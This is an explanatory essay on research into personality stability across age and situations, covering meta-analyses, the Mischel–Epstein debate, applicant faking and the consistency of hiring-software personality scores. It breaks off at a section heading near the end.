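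On the same blog, Schimmack also argues that if people need to be agreeable, calm and conscientious to hold a job and raise children, one would expect these traits to be ready by the time adult life begins, and it is hard to see why they would still be maturing at 55. Supporters of lifelong change answer with social investment theory. They think adult roles cause the maturing, because a job or a family rewards people for being dependable, so the change has to come after the role.

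Evidence against the plaster hypothesis accumulated quickly in the 2000s. In *Development of Personality in Early and Middle Adulthood*, Srivastava, John and colleagues (2003) tested it on 132,515 people aged 21 to 60 who had filled in a Big Five questionnaire online. If traits stop changing at 30, average scores should be the same at every later age. Instead, conscientiousness and agreeableness were higher at later ages throughout the range, and neuroticism was lower among older women, though not among older men. But each participant answered only once, so the differences could be explained equally well by the 60-year-olds having grown up in a different era from the 21-year-olds.

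Studies that follow the same people avoid this problem. *Patterns of mean-level change in personality traits across the life course* (Roberts, Walton and Viechtbauer, 2006) combined 92 samples. Conscientiousness, emotional stability and social dominance, the assertive side of extraversion, all increased, especially between 20 and 40. Openness and social vitality, the sociable side of extraversion, rose in adolescence and fell in old age. Agreeableness changed only in old age. The newer meta-analysis by Bleidorn and colleagues covered mean-level change in 276 samples with 242,542 people. It found slightly less total change over a lifetime, except in emotional stability, which rose more than earlier estimates had suggested and kept rising. *Using Within-Person Change in Three Large Panel Studies to Estimate Personality Age Trajectories* (Seifert, Rohrer and Schmukle, 2023) summarises the two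 meta-analyses as showing changes of about 0.5 to 1 standard deviation across traits.

Schimmack distrusts such totals. In *The Black Box of Meta-Analysis* (Replication Index, 2019), he points out that a rise of half a standard deviation over 40 years is only about 0.12 standard deviations per decade, and less over the shorter gaps that many studies cover. Small flaws in method can hide or imitate an effect of that size, and adding up many short studies to estimate change over a lifetime also adds up their flaws. He recommends relying on large panels that have followed the same people for a decade or more.

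### Average change from 15 to 90

*Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright and colleagues, 2026) uses data from eight such panels and a survey of the public. In January 2025 the researchers recruited 887 American adults, representative of the population by age, sex and race, and asked them to rate how much each of 25 characteristics changes on average between the ages of 15 and 90, from 0 ("not at all") to 11 ("a lot"). Half of the participants finished within five minutes, so the ratings are first impressions, which suited the purpose.

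The Big Five traits received average ratings from 4.58 for extraversion to 5.87 for conscientiousness, and all five were among the seven characteristics that people thought changed least. Ratings for personality as a group were 0.86 standard deviations below people's typical rating, while ratings for finances were 0.69 standard deviations above it.

Wright and colleagues used four panels from the United States, two from Germany and one each from Australia and the Netherlands. Together, the panels included 166,971 people who had answered a Big Five questionnaire at least once. The researchers estimated the average level of each trait at every age and measured change in two ways. Net change is the difference between the average at 15 and the average at 90. Cumulative change is the sum of all the yearly changes, counting both rises and falls as positive. If a group's average climbs from 14 to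 16 and then drops to 15, the net change is 1 and the cumulative change is 3.

| Characteristic | Net change, age 15 to 90 (SD) | Cumulative change (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | −0.78 | 1.29 |
| Openness | −0.54 | 1.58 |
| Neuroticism | −0.40 | 1.43 |
| Agreeableness | +0.22 | 1.48 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.48 | 1.91 |
| Life satisfaction | −0.51 | 1.38 |
| Self-esteem | +0.22 | 1.43 |
| Personal income | +0.46 | 2.28 |
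| Health limitations | +1.99 | 2.20 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.78 standard deviations means the average 90-year-old scores lower in extraversion than about 78% of 15-year-olds. Conscientiousness rose about as much as personal income did. None of the 27 characteristics outside the Big Five had a significantly larger cumulative change than conscientiousness.

The cumulative figures need more caution than the net ones. Each yearly average is an estimate with some error, and adding up absolute differences counts this error as change. By a rough calculation, if a trait's average never moved and each age's estimate were off by an independent random error of 0.02 standard deviations, the cumulative change over 75 years would be about 1.7. This error seems to affect the American panels, which have less data at many ages. In those four panels alone, the cumulative change in conscientiousness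 is 3.53, nearly twice the figure for all eight. Wright and colleagues warn that the American estimates are imprecise and tend to be inflated. The net changes in conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism are also close to zero in the American panels, so the average rise in maturity is less certain for Americans than for the full set.

The claim that personality traits are "less stable than people think" is about how they rank against other characteristics. The public rated change on a scale of 0 to 11, which can't be converted into standard deviations, so the researchers compared how each characteristic ranked among the 24 covered by both halves of the study. People got the general order roughly right, with a correlation of 0.59 between their ratings and net change, but they ranked all five personality traits too low for change. They may still have judged fairly well how much personality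 changes and overestimated how much the other characteristics do.

All of these results describe averages, so the study provides no evidence that people change rank relative to one another. Wright and colleagues list this among its limitations, and also note that an average conceals how individuals differ. The yearly changes are also small. Conscientiousness changed by an average of 0.026 standard deviations from one year of age to the next, so over five years in a job the average would typically shift by about an eighth of a standard deviation at most.

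### Age, birth year and the calendar

A change in the average between two surveys can have causes other than ageing. It may be a cohort effect, in which people born in different years differ because they grew up in different conditions. It may also be a period effect, in which the answers of people of all ages shift because of, for example, a recession or a change in how people talk about mental health.

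No amount of data fully separates the three. Roemer, Bonner and colleagues, in *Beyond age and generations*, explain that a person's age is always the calendar year minus the year of birth, so every estimate depends on an assumption. Suppose each influence follows a straight line:

score = a × age + p × calendar year + c × birth year

Adding any number to a and to c, and subtracting it from p, leaves every predicted score unchanged. The same data could therefore mean that people become calmer as they age, or that ageing does nothing and the whole country is becoming calmer. Only bends in the line are free of this ambiguity. If conscientiousness rises steeply until 35 and then levels off, no steady change over time or between generations can produce that shape.

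Schimmack thinks psychologists have mistaken the effects of historical change for the effects of ageing. In Replication Index's *Open-SOEP* (2019), he divided the members of the German Socio-Economic Panel into seven cohorts by birth year, from 1918–28 to 1978–88, and compared their average trait scores in 2005, 2009 and 2013.

| Trait | Youngest cohort compared with oldest (SD) | Change from 2005 to 2013 (SD) |
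|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.72 | No clear trend |
| Extraversion | +0.34 | −0.01 |
| Agreeableness | −0.38 | −0.09 |
| Neuroticism | −0.09 | −0.13 |
| Conscientiousness | No general trend, but the youngest scored very low | +0.21 in the youngest cohort, −0.22 in the oldest |

Differences between cohorts were mostly larger than changes over time, and Schimmack attributes them to a culture that had become more individualistic. He did not change his mind after adding the 2017 survey, in which all five averages were lower than in 2005, by 0.05 to 0.26. He argues that a general decline looks more like a change in how people answer the questionnaire than like personal growth. But these averages cover adults of all ages, so a rise among the young and a fall among the old would largely cancel out.

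In 2021 Schimmack fitted a model that allowed for straight-line cohort and period effects and looked for curves in the effect of age. Conscientiousness rose until about 35 and then stayed level. Agreeableness fell with age, contrary to the maturation theory, and neuroticism hardly changed. Schimmack acknowledges on Replication Index that the model may overcorrect, since a steady effect of age can show up as an effect of time. He also cites Graham and colleagues (2020), who combined 16 longitudinal studies and found slight decreases in conscientiousness and neuroticism and no reliable change in agreeableness.

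His most recent target is Seifert, Rohrer and Schmukle's analysis of 15,268 Australians, 22,833 Germans and 10,163 Dutch people. They used a fixed effects model, which compares each person only with the same person at other ages. This removes the effect of anything that stays constant for a person, including year of birth. They found moderate to large changes, mostly toward maturity at younger ages. Later in life, neuroticism continued to fall in all three countries, while the evidence for conscientiousness and agreeableness was mixed. Individual questionnaire items sometimes changed differently from other items for the same trait, so two questionnaires for that trait may show different changes with age.

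Replication Index's *Personality Development is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) calls their conclusion false. Schimmack argues that comparing people with themselves removes cohort effects but can't separate ageing from period effects, because everyone in a panel ages by the same amount between surveys. He adds that all the German cohorts moved in parallel by only 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations, as they would under a period effect.

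He is right about the confounding, but wrong that his opponents never mention it. Seifert and colleagues state that their method cannot guarantee that it isolates the effect of age, because historical circumstances change as people get older. They claim only that it needs fewer assumptions than the alternatives. His own figures also don't fit the parallel pattern, since conscientiousness rose among the youngest Germans and fell among the oldest. He also compares changes over eight years with differences between people born 60 years apart. The gap of 0.72 in openness amounts to 0.12 per decade of birth, so a shift of 0.1 to 0.2 in eight years is at least as fast.

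Wright and colleagues dealt with the problem by assuming that long-run trends come from age. They gave every age its own estimate and treated 20 birth cohorts and each survey year as random deviations around those estimates. This handles irregular disturbances well, such as one bad year or one unusual generation, but the age estimates would tend to include any steady drift across cohorts or survey years. Because the panels came from four countries and included people born between 1902 and 2008, one country's history is less likely to explain the results, though a trend common to rich Western countries still could.

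Fitzenberger, Mena and colleagues (2021), a team of economists, analysed the German panel and found some support for each side. They tested statistically whether age, period and cohort effects could be separated. The age profile was similar across cohorts but not flat, and there were also sizeable differences between periods. The best-supported change is the rise in conscientiousness from the late teens to the mid-thirties, since Schimmack finds it too and a steady drift could not produce its curved shape. How much people change on average after that, apart from changes in the society around them, is still unknown.

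### Genes, work and life events

That rise coincides with the end of biological development and the start of most people's working lives. Genes have a moderate influence on personality, and Wright and colleagues note that some people misread this as meaning that personality can't change. Genetically informed studies, such as comparisons of twins, suggest that genes contribute about equally to stability throughout life. The environment's contribution grows from almost nothing in early childhood to a moderate level in adulthood, which accounts for most of the increase in stability with age. Adults may keep the same rank relative to other people partly because their surroundings change less than they used to.

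Schimmack used the German data to estimate how much of the rise in conscientiousness was associated with employment and marriage. Marriage was a useful test because Germans tend to settle down with a partner in their thirties, when biological maturation should be over, but it made practically no difference. Employment had a gradual effect that reversed after about 55, as people retired. Influences he did not measure produced a sudden rise in the early twenties, which looks more like maturation. He concludes on Replication Index that maturation and work each partly explain the rise. However, the data cannot rule out that people who are becoming more conscientious find and keep jobs more easily.

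It is unclear whether the decline after retirement reflects a change in personality. A retired person who reports working less thoroughly than before may have changed, or may just have fewer tasks that require thoroughness. To find out, researchers would need to observe how the same people behave outside work.

Single life events have little effect on personality traits on average. In *Personality at midlife*, Costa, McCrae and two colleagues found that life events in general had very little influence on trait levels, with some signs of an effect for changes of job and marital status. Conscientiousness fell slightly, although they had expected it to rise. According to Seifert and colleagues, more recent studies of becoming a parent, a partner or an employee have not consistently found the changes that social investment theory predicts. Wright and colleagues agree that the average effects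 are small and inconsistent, but add that people respond differently. If divorce made one person more anxious and another calmer by the same amount, the average would not change.

### Therapy, apps and deliberate change

Treatment has larger effects than most life events. *A Systematic Review of Personality Trait Change Through Intervention* (Roberts, Luo and colleagues, 2017) pooled 207 studies that measured traits during an intervention, usually psychotherapy. Over an average of 24 weeks, traits changed by 0.37 standard deviations. Emotional stability improved most, followed by extraversion. Patients with anxiety disorders changed the most and those in treatment for substance use the least. The type of therapy made little difference.

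Many of these studies had no control group, and people tend to seek help when they feel at their worst, so some would have improved anyway. Neuroticism questionnaires also ask about worry and low mood, so recovering from a depressive episode can lower the score without the underlying trait changing. But true experiments in the review gave similar results, and the changes persisted in studies that followed people after treatment ended. A passing mood therefore probably doesn't explain all of the change, though patients who had recovered from depression and stayed well would show the same pattern.

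Most job applicants are not patients, so trials with the general population are more relevant to hiring. *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention* (Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest early one. The researchers recruited 1,523 people who wanted to change a trait and gave them a smartphone coaching app for three months. They randomly assigned some to start at once and the others to wait a month. In that month, those with the app reported more change than those still waiting. Over the whole programme, people who wanted to increase a trait reported a gain of 0.52 standard deviations, and people who wanted to decrease one reported a drop of 0.58. The changes were still there three months after the programme ended.

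Self-reports may exaggerate the change, because people who have spent three months trying to become more organized want to believe that it worked. The reported gain of 0.52 is also suspiciously large, slightly more than the whole net rise in conscientiousness between ages 15 and 90 in the eight panels. Stieger and colleagues therefore also asked the participants' friends, relatives and partners. These observers saw an increase of 0.35 in people who wanted to increase a trait, about two-thirds of the self-reported gain. In people who wanted to decrease one, they saw a drop of 0.22, which was too uncertain to distinguish from no change. The participants probably did change, but by less than they thought, unless the observers knew about the effort and were generous in their ratings.

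The trial does not show how long such changes last. Everyone on the waiting list received the app after a month, so the three-month follow-up had no untreated group for comparison. That follow-up is also short compared with the years that an employer cares about. A 2024 review of the research on deliberate change, by three of the five researchers who wrote the 2026 study of averages, describes the evidence that targeted interventions work as promising but initial.

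The evidence on ordinary self-help is less encouraging. *Psychological traits predict who uses self-help products* (Krämer, Asselmann and colleagues, 2026) found no link between using these products and changes in personality over two years. This was not a trial, because people chose whether to use the products, and those who buy self-help books may already be struggling. But most people who try to change do so without a structured three-month programme, and their personality scores may not change even after two years of effort.

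## Whether people behave alike across situations

A person can be quiet at work and loud at home for decades, so stability over time doesn't guarantee consistency across situations. Cross-situational consistency is the degree to which people who show more of a trait than others in one situation also do so in other situations. Researchers measure it by observing the same people in two situations and correlating the results. Most people talk more at a party than in a library, but this doesn't lower the correlation as long as those who talk most at the party also talk most in the library.

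Employers rely on people behaving consistently across situations whenever they use behaviour outside a job to predict behaviour in it. Software that scores an applicant's weekend posts is useful only if people who seem disorganized at weekends also tend to be disorganized at work. Consistency across situations is hard to separate completely from stability over time. Diener and Larsen (1984) point out in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses* that some time always passes between two situations, and that no situation recurs in exactly the same form.

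### Mischel's argument

In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel published *Personality and Assessment*, a review that set off more than a decade of dispute. His argument had roughly four steps:

1. If behaviour directly expresses traits, a person who has more of a trait than others will show more of it in many different situations.
2. People should then rank in about the same order in every situation, so their behaviour in one should correlate strongly with their behaviour in another.
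3. When researchers observe behaviour itself, these correlations are low.
4. Behaviour therefore doesn't directly express broad traits, and a trait score is a poor guide to what someone will do in a particular situation.

The standard evidence for the low correlations comes from the 1920s, when Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal in settings that included classroom tests, party games and athletic contests. On average, a child's honesty on one test correlated with their honesty on another at only a little over 0.2. At a correlation of 0.2, a child who cheats more than a classmate in one setting has about a 56% chance of cheating more than that classmate in another.

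Theodore Newcomb found a similar result in 1929 when he studied how extraverted 51 boys were in 21 situations at a summer camp. He used daily records of behaviour, such as how much of the time each boy talked at meals, and the average correlation across situations was about 0.14. Mischel (2004) reports in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* that the result shocked Newcomb so much that he eventually became a social psychologist instead. Questionnaires did not predict behaviour much better. Researchers usually found correlations of 0.20 to 0.30 between a questionnaire score and behaviour measured in some other way, which Mischel's book called the "personality coefficient". Even a correlation of 0.30 accounts for only 9% of the variance in that behaviour.

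Mischel's book disputed the assumption that people show a trait to the same degree in every situation. He accepted that traits are stable over time, and in 1979 he described that stability as substantial. Many psychologists read the book as an attempt to abolish their field, which he considered a misreading.

Some of Mischel's critics accepted the low correlations between people's behaviour in different situations but disputed what he concluded from them. Alker argued in 1972 that one trait can produce different behaviour in different situations. An anxious employee might talk too much in one meeting and say nothing in the next. This is plausible, but it makes the trait harder to test, since almost any behaviour might count as a sign of it. Bem and Allen proposed in 1974 that only some people are consistent on a given trait, and that researchers should pick out those who see themselves as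 consistent. Mischel and Peake tested this idea by repeatedly observing 63 students at Carleton College in classrooms, dormitories and the library. Students who considered themselves consistently conscientious were not significantly more consistent across situations than those who considered themselves variable.

### Epstein's reply

Seymour Epstein challenged the low correlations in 1979, arguing that a single act is a poor measure of a trait, just as one question is a poor test of what a student knows. A punctual person may miss a train, and a dishonest child may not notice the chance to cheat. Epstein showed that measures of several kinds of behaviour became more reliable as researchers averaged over more occasions.

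A short calculation explains why. Suppose every act reflects partly a lasting tendency and partly whatever was peculiar to the occasion. If single acts correlate at r, the tendency accounts for a share r of the variance in each act, and the occasion accounts for the remaining 1 − r. Adding up k acts multiplies the variance due to the tendency by k², because the tendency pushes every act in the same direction. It multiplies the variance due to the occasions only by k, because unrelated influences partly cancel out. The correlation between the total of k acts and the total of another k acts is the tendency's share of the variance:

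k²·r ÷ (k²·r + k·(1 − r)) = k·r ÷ (1 + (k − 1)·r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists have had since the early twentieth century. If single acts correlate at 0.20, the average of 20 acts correlates with the average of 20 others at

20 × 0.20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.20) = 4 ÷ 4.8 ≈ 0.83

| Acts in each average | If single acts correlate at 0.20 | If single acts correlate at 0.14, as in Newcomb's camp |
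|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The correlations that Mischel cited against broad traits are compatible with large, dependable differences between people in their average behaviour. Averaging also helps explain why studies that use ratings tend to find more consistency than studies that count single acts, since a rater who has known someone for weeks has already averaged over many occasions. Diener and Larsen cite research on young delinquents in which independent raters found correlations across situations of 0.42 for apathy and 0.52 for angry defiance, while a 1936 study of single instances of punctuality found very little consistency.

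Diener and Larsen also tested the reply themselves. For six weeks, 42 students at the University of Illinois wore watches with alarms that went off at two random times a day, and they reported how they felt at that moment. The researchers used the 3,512 reports to compare work with recreation, company with solitude, and novel situations with typical ones. The students' averages were mostly very consistent across situations and over time, although single reports rarely were. Average positive feeling in one three-week period correlated at 0.79 with the average in the other, and average negative feeling at 0.81. But the sample was small, and feelings may well carry over between situations more easily than behaviour does, since people at work are rewarded and punished more for what they do than for how they feel.

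### What averaging leaves out

*How Similar Are Students' Aggregated State Emotions to Their Self-Reported Trait Emotions?* (2025) observes that the dispute was about whether traits exist in the form psychologists had assumed, and that Epstein answered with a better way of measuring them. His answer works for questions about average behavior but helps much less with questions about a single act. If single acts correlate with one another at 0.20, the average of 20 acts correlates with the next act at only 0.41, and averaging thousands could never raise that above 0.45, the square root of 0.20. An employer who wants to know whether a new cashier will take money from the till on a particular evening therefore gains little from even a perfect measure of the cashier's general honesty.

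Most employers care about a person's average behavior over many days of work. But that average is for one situation, and the formula applies to acts drawn from the same mix of situations. Suppose a researcher records how much people talk in 20 meetings and at 20 parties. The averages for meetings and for parties may each be highly reliable while the correlation between them is still low. Recording more parties would not raise the correlation much, because the remaining disagreement comes from a lasting difference between how people behave at parties and in meetings.

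Epstein himself warned that inappropriate averaging can lose information and even reduce reliability and validity. In *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, Mischel and Shoda (1995) compare an overall trait score to a statement about climate. Knowing that San Francisco is generally cooler and wetter than Los Angeles is useful, but forecasters need to know more than that to predict the weather.

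Research on hiring gives some support to measuring people in situations that resemble the job. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report average correlations with job performance of 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.33 for work samples, in which applicants carry out part of the job. The correlation for conscientiousness, the best predictor among the Big Five, is 0.21. These figures are corrected, though more cautiously than in older meta-analyses. Work samples also measure skill, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the situation. But a trait questionnaire has to predict performance in a setting less like the test.

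### Stable if-then patterns

If people have lasting differences in how they respond to particular situations, Epstein averaged away part of their personality. Mischel and Yuichi Shoda looked for such patterns at a summer camp that treated children with behaviour problems, mainly aggression and poor self-control. The children were 7 to 13 years old, and observers watched each one for an average of 167 hours over six weeks.

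To learn which situations mattered to the children, the researchers asked children and staff to describe individual campers and noted the conditions they mentioned, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". From these descriptions they chose five situations: a peer teasing or threatening the child, a peer approaching in a friendly way, an adult praising the child, an adult warning the child, and an adult giving the child a time out.

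They then compared each child with the average child in the same situation. This removed the effect of the situation itself, since nearly everyone is more aggressive when teased than when praised. If only the trait mattered, an aggressive child would be above average by about the same amount in all five situations, and any remaining variation would be noise. The correlation between the patterns in the two halves of a child's observations would then average zero.

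The average correlation between a child's two patterns across the five situations was above zero for every kind of behaviour the researchers could test. It was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly or helpful talk. Child 9 was over two standard deviations more verbally aggressive than average when an adult gave a warning, but less aggressive than average when a peer approached in a friendly way. Child 28 was most aggressive when peers were friendly and not especially aggressive when warned. The correlation between the two patterns was 0.89 for Child 9 and 0.49 for Child 28. When the researchers looked only at the three unpleasant situations, the average correlations were still 0.48 for verbal aggression and 0.45 for compliance, so the children were not just responding to whether an encounter was pleasant.

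Mischel and Shoda explain these if-then patterns by differences in how people interpret a situation, what they expect to happen and what they want from it. A child who takes a friendly approach as mockery will respond with anger every time. The thoughts and feelings that a situation sets off may be very stable even though behaviour varies from one situation to another.

Mischel and Shoda's theory may also explain why people feel more consistent than the correlations suggest. When they went back to the Carleton data, they found that students who saw themselves as consistently conscientious had if-then patterns that repeated with a correlation of nearly 0.5. Among students who saw themselves as inconsistent, the patterns hardly repeated at all.

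The camp observations were unusually good, but they covered a narrow group over a single summer. They can't show that an adult's pattern lasts for years, and the correlations for whining and friendly talk are weak. If-then patterns also don't rule out general traits. Mischel later described a person's average level and the pattern around it as two coexisting kinds of consistency, and he accepted that averaging had amply demonstrated the first.

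One of his examples applies to hiring. In it, two people are equally aggressive on average. One is hostile to people he has power over and charming to people who have power over him, and the other is the reverse. An interviewer has power over both, so the one who would bully his staff makes the better impression.

### Variation from hour to hour

In *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality* (2001), William Fleeson had students rate their current behaviour on the Big Five traits five times a day for two to three weeks. Most students varied a great deal, and the same person might be talkative at noon and withdrawn by four. Yet each student's average was steady from one part of the study to another. Fleeson concluded that a trait is best thought of as a distribution of momentary states. Two people may both range from silent to exuberant, but one spends more time near the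 exuberant end.

The Spearman-Brown formula helps explain how single reports can be weakly correlated while an average of many is highly reliable. If two randomly chosen reports by the same person correlate at only 0.25, an average of 70 reports has a reliability of 70 × 0.25 ÷ (1 + 69 × 0.25), or about 0.96.

Fleeson and Gallagher later pooled a number of such studies. *How Stable, Really?*, a paper on fluctuations in personality and mood, reports that across these studies, people's scores on ordinary trait questionnaires generally predicted their average behaviour, but behaviour varied more within one person than between people. In the words of the original study, "the typical individual routinely and regularly expressed most levels of most states".

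Age seems to make little difference to how steady people's averages are. *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* reports that older adults' averages from one week to the next correlated at 0.96 for neurotic experiences and 0.95 for extraverted ones. How much each person varied was also fairly stable, with correlations of 0.69 and 0.82.

These figures are impressive, but people usually have the same job, household and friends from one week to the next. Someone who sells cars all day may be talkative on average mainly because of the job. A steady average therefore reflects both the person and their routine, and a new job changes that routine.

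*Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (Bauditz, Gander and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test, collected 72,211 reports from 1,596 German-speaking adults, whose average age was about 29. Participants rated their current personality states and their impression of the situation, and noted who they were with, where they were and what they were doing. Differences between people accounted for 48% of the variance in momentary extraversion and 58% in agreeableness, with the other traits in between. The rest was variation within the same person, including measurement error. Several earlier studies attributed only 18% to 33% of the variance to differences between people, so the split depends considerably on the questions and the sample.

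The study also found something like if-then patterns in adults. People differed in how their states varied with their impressions of a situation, and statistical models that allowed for these differences fitted the data best. Some links reversed depending on the activity. For example, when people felt that there was a job to be done, they were more conscientious than usual if they were working but less conscientious than usual if they were relaxing, perhaps because they were putting the job off. Of 450 such comparisons between circumstances, 158 showed a statistically significant difference.

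Bauditz and colleagues also tested how much depends on interpretation by putting students through scripted online discussions, where everyone faced nearly the same situation. The links between impressions of the situation and states were very similar to those in daily life, with a correlation of 0.89 across 40 pairs. This fits Mischel and Shoda's emphasis on what a situation means to the person. However, participants rated the situation and themselves at the same time, so a bad mood could have affected both ratings. Most of the links were also small, and a model that allows for individual differences doesn't show that each person's pattern would recur a year later.

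### Questionnaires that say "at work"

Most personality questionnaires ask how people are in general, so respondents have to average their behavior across situations themselves. Some statements still imply a situation. *If Gordon Allport was right, the Likert-type personality scales must be very poor descriptors of personality* (2025) compared both kinds of statement in a long Big Five questionnaire. In two studies, people answered statements that implied a situation less consistently than statements that implied none. Even a vague hint of a situation seems to remind people of different occasions, and general statements may produce more consistent answers by hiding this variation.

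An employer can make the statements in a personality test specific to work, for example by changing "I pay attention to details" to "I pay attention to details at work". *Frame-of-Reference Effects on Personality Scale Scores and Criterion-Related Validity* describes experiments in which people gave more favourable answers to statements about work than to general ones. People apparently describe themselves somewhat differently when they think about work. This is expected if behaviour depends on the situation, but they may also be describing the employee they would like to be.

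The change in wording also affects prediction. Shaffer and Postlethwaite (2012), in *A matter of context*, compared the two kinds of questionnaire in a meta-analysis, and Sackett and colleagues give these more recent estimates of the correlation with job performance:

| Trait | Questionnaires overall | Questionnaires about work |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Emotional stability | 0.09 | 0.23 |
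| Extraversion | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Agreeableness | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Openness | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The correlation at least doubles for emotional stability and openness and nearly doubles for extraversion and agreeableness. Conscientiousness gains least, perhaps because questions about chores and plans already make people think of work. When a few added words narrow the question to one situation, the answers predict behaviour there better, which is the clearest practical evidence for Mischel's side of the argument. The two columns draw on different sets of studies, so part of the gain may have other causes. A correlation of 0.25 still accounts for only about 6% of the differences in performance.

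Schlotzhauer, Ng and Su (2024), in *How to Frame the Frame of Reference*, gave 399 workers two versions of a personality test at different times. One version added the work context to every statement, and the other told people once, at the start, to think about work. The results favoured the first version, probably because people forget the instruction after a page or two.

Software that scores a resume or a social media profile has no equivalent of these words. It can use only the situations the applicant happened to write about.

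### Applicants and people with nothing at stake

Applying for a job is itself a situation in which people behave differently. In the experiments on wording, people told to answer as applicants also gave more favourable answers. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Job Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (Birkeland et al., 2006) combined 33 studies that compared real applicants with non-applicants. Applicants scored higher by 0.45 standard deviations on conscientiousness, 0.44 on emotional stability, 0.13 on openness and 0.11 on extraversion. If scores follow a bell curve, the average applicant scores higher on conscientiousness than about 67% of non-applicants.

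Some of this gap may be real, because careful people may apply for more jobs or get further in the process. But the gaps were largest on the traits that nearly every employer wants, and the ranking of traits by gap size changed for some jobs, such as sales. Applicants seem to adjust their answers to the position.

People also differ in how much they exaggerate, which changes how some of them rank. An honest applicant who scores 15 on the four-item conscientiousness scale may rank below one who would ordinarily score 14 but exaggerates by two points when applying.

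The usual validity studies provide little evidence of how much accuracy personality tests lose when the people taking them are applying for a job. Sackett and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the studies in meta-analyses of selection methods tested current employees. Employees' answers may predict performance better than applicants' answers, and few studies follow real applicants into work.

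### One applicant's resume, posts and interview

Suppose an applicant for an accounting job has a resume that lists audits she finished early, ten years of posts joking about lost keys and missed trains, and a recorded interview in which she gives short, exact answers. Mischel attacked the assumption that people behave alike across situations. If that assumption is right, she should appear about equally conscientious in all three, compared with other applicants, and the jokes would be hard to explain.

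Epstein's argument implies that a single joke or interview answer is weak evidence of someone's personality, so any two will often disagree. Hundreds of posts should give a steadier score than five interview answers, and combining different sources should give the best estimate of how conscientious a candidate is overall. But the posts can only show how she behaves in the kinds of situations she posts about.

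Under Mischel and Shoda's theory, an accountant could be careful with clients' money and careless with her own keys, and still be both in ten years. Her scores from the two settings would then differ in the same direction every time, and more material wouldn't bring them together. A combined score would fall somewhere in the middle and describe her accurately in neither setting. The employer would do better to rely on evidence from situations that resemble the job.

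Fleeson's results suggest caution about the interview in particular, because it records less than an hour of a person's behavior, which varies from hour to hour. A second interview on another day might give a noticeably different score, while two long stretches of posts should give similar scores if the person's life hasn't changed much.

She also wrote the resume and did the interview to get a job, but wrote the posts for her friends. If she appears highly conscientious in both the resume and the interview, part of the reason may be that she was trying to impress the same employer both times.

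## Why a stable trait would require a stable score

Suppose software rates the accountant 9 out of 10 for conscientiousness from her resume and 4 out of 10 from her posts. The gap is evidence against the software only if the two scores should match. The textbook chapter *Psychological Measurement* gives the usual reason to expect a match: if researchers assume that a quality is consistent over time, their scores for it should be consistent too. Someone who is highly intelligent today will be highly intelligent next week, so a good intelligence test should give roughly the same result next week. Sloane and colleagues applied this reasoning to scores from different file types and situations, as well as different dates. That is a large extension, because a resume and a set of posts differ in much more than their dates.

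### The argument, premise by premise

With the missing parts filled in, the argument about any two scores for the same person runs:

1. The score measures a personality trait and little else.
2. The trait is the same on both occasions.
3. Both inputs contain enough evidence of the trait.
4. The user treats the two scores as interchangeable.
5. So the two scores should agree.

"Should" has two meanings in the conclusion. The first three premises give reason to expect agreement, as in "the train should arrive at noon." The fourth makes agreement a requirement, because someone will rely on it. "Agree" means match to within measurement error, since different inputs will rarely give identical scores.

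If two scores differ by more than that, at least one of the first three premises is false, but we can't tell which from the scores alone. Whichever it is, the employer was wrong to treat the scores as interchangeable.

A score can reflect more than the trait it is meant to measure, even when the trait is as simple as height. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, imagine a person whose measured height varies by several inches from day to day because the measurements include shoes. They also describe a real case from the British welfare system, which calculated claimants' income over a one-month period starting when they claimed. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit. The wages were steady, but the calculated income also depended on the date of the claim. Personality-testing software would have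 the same fault if it gave higher conscientiousness scores to longer resumes.

Jacobs and Wallach define retest reliability as agreement over time, "assuming that the construct has not changed". Most adults get slightly shorter as they age, so an accurate tape measure can give a lower reading at 80 than at 40. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with over 26 years' experience, who received 6 out of 100 from a statistical model of teaching effectiveness one year and 96 the next. Hardly anyone's teaching can improve that much in a year, so the problem was almost certainly in the score. Personality is also unlikely to change much in a few months, so a large difference between two scores that far apart would suggest a problem with the test. Over a decade, the assumption that the trait has not changed is weaker.

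Vocabulary tests illustrate why a stable score requires enough evidence. The chapter *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* points out that English may have more than 500,000 words, so a tester has to pick a sample. Someone who knows 60% of them might easily get two right on one five-word test and four on another. On two 200-word tests, the same person would probably get close to 120 right each time. Like the five-word test, a resume that contains only job titles and dates provides too little evidence for a stable score, at least for traits such as agreeableness.

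Two sets of scores need to agree only if someone will use them interchangeably. The US Army needed such agreement in the First World War, when it tested recruits with an intelligence test called the Army Alpha. According to *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025), the test's developers made several versions to prevent cheating. They assigned questions to versions at random, checked how difficult each version was, and treated scores on the versions they kept as interchangeable. An employer who ranks some applicants by their resumes and others by their LinkedIn pages also treats their scores as interchangeable, but nobody has made the two sources alike.

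### What the three assumptions in the audit presuppose

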